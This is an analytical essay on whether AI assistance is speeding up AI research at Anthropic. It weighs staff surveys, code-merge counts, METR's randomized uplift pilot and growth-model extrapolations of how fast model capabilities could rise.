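In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in the code its engineers merge into the company's software. Code is easy to count, but more code need not mean more progress. A reader of Kwa's essay on what the figure implies for researchers pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on the other work each piece of code requires, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise would then mean that AI had also taken over much of that other work, or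 that engineers now merge more code for each useful result. Another reader described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

The self-reports rise quickly from model to model, but Anthropic gathered them in different ways. The figure for Opus 4.5, a mean above 3, comes from heavy users, and *wunan's Shortform* quotes a suspicion that it was inflated. The figure of 12 is an average from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

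METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), used a randomized experiment instead of relying on opinions or lines of code. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

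This pilot compares one model with another, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. But it comes close to measuring how much a better model raises research effort, which Cunningham, Wu and colleagues had no measure of. They estimate that each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to keep the growth rate constant. A factor of 1.8 would be enough only if the two models were less than about four points apart, and they are probably further apart. The task was also better suited to AI than most research is, because it had a single number to improve.

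### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra uses the doubled pace to estimate how much AI is helping researchers. AI capability depends on better software and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

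Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments keeps growing as before, a software gain of 2 to 3 times requires the square of that gain in labour, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

The agreement is weak support, because the polls are informal and the calculation assumes a fixed supply of chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased that supply in step with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, software would improve in direct proportion to the increase. A gain of 2 to 3 times would then be enough at the start.

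Cotra's argument about easy ideas also applies to the future. In Jones's equation, a constant growth rate requires research effort to keep growing, and doubling that rate requires effort to grow twice as fast. If effort had to double every year to sustain the old pace, it would have to quadruple every year to sustain twice that pace. Hiring might still supply one of those doublings each year, but AI would have to supply the other. If AI's help rose tenfold and then stayed there, progress would speed up for a while and later slow towards its old rate.

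### One step up or continuing acceleration

METR's comparison gives an average rate for each of two periods, and at least three processes could produce the same two averages. Anthropic may have made a one-time gain, for instance by introducing a larger kind of model. It may have moved to a higher but steady rate, sustained by AI tools, hiring and chips. Or each improvement may be speeding up the next, so that the rate is still rising. The table shows how many index points Anthropic would gain after October 2026 in each case.

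| What happened | Gain after three months | Gain after six months |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain, then the old rate | 4 | 8 |
| Steady rate at the new level | 7 | 15 |
| Continuing acceleration | 12 | 29 |

The last row comes from fitting the growth equation to the two measured rates. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues estimated 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. With that value, p is about 1.16, and the formula reaches infinity about a year after October 2026. Cotra similarly warns that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

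That date is extremely sensitive to the measured increase in the rate. If the rate rose by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9, the same equation puts the singularity about two years away. A factor of 2.8 puts it four months away, and a factor of 1.1, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, puts it about 12 years away. All these factors fall within METR's published ranges.

Evidence of continuing acceleration would require a third period with a rate clearly above 29 points a year. The increase should appear in several models, including unreleased ones, so that one unusually large model can't account for it. It should also appear on new, harder tests, since current models already score near the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Staff, experiment chips and spending would have to grow no faster than they did in the past year, because faster growth in any of them could produce the same increase.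 A third period at 29 points a year would not show that AI's help had stopped growing, since holding that rate probably takes more help every year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024. The best scores on Epoch's index then rose in roughly a straight line for about a year, so the new technique had raised the rate of progress once without starting a continuing acceleration.

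Some evidence hints that the present case may differ. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. If so, the rate was still rising within METR's second period. But this reading depends on a few scores with wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise.

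### Whether friction is holding progress back

Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026, predicted that friction would keep progress closer to linear than exponential. The figures from Anthropic support the part about friction. Its engineers merged eight times as much code and its staff felt they worked 12 times as fast, but its models improved only about twice as fast. Even if the staff figures are far too high, much of the gain in staff speed does not lead to faster model improvement. A faster researcher still has to wait for training runs, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

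The second half is harder to test, because Lambert did not specify a scale. On the capability index, progress was already linear before October 2025. If friction had cancelled AI's help, the slope would have stayed at about 15 points a year, but METR's central estimate is nearly twice that. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Friction may still prevent the rate from rising further. A loop as weak as the one Cunningham, Wu and colleagues estimated could double the pace of progress and then accelerate no further.

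The index also gives little information about the work where Lambert expects the most friction. Anthropic found in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but was much weaker at judging which goals to pursue. METR likewise found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".
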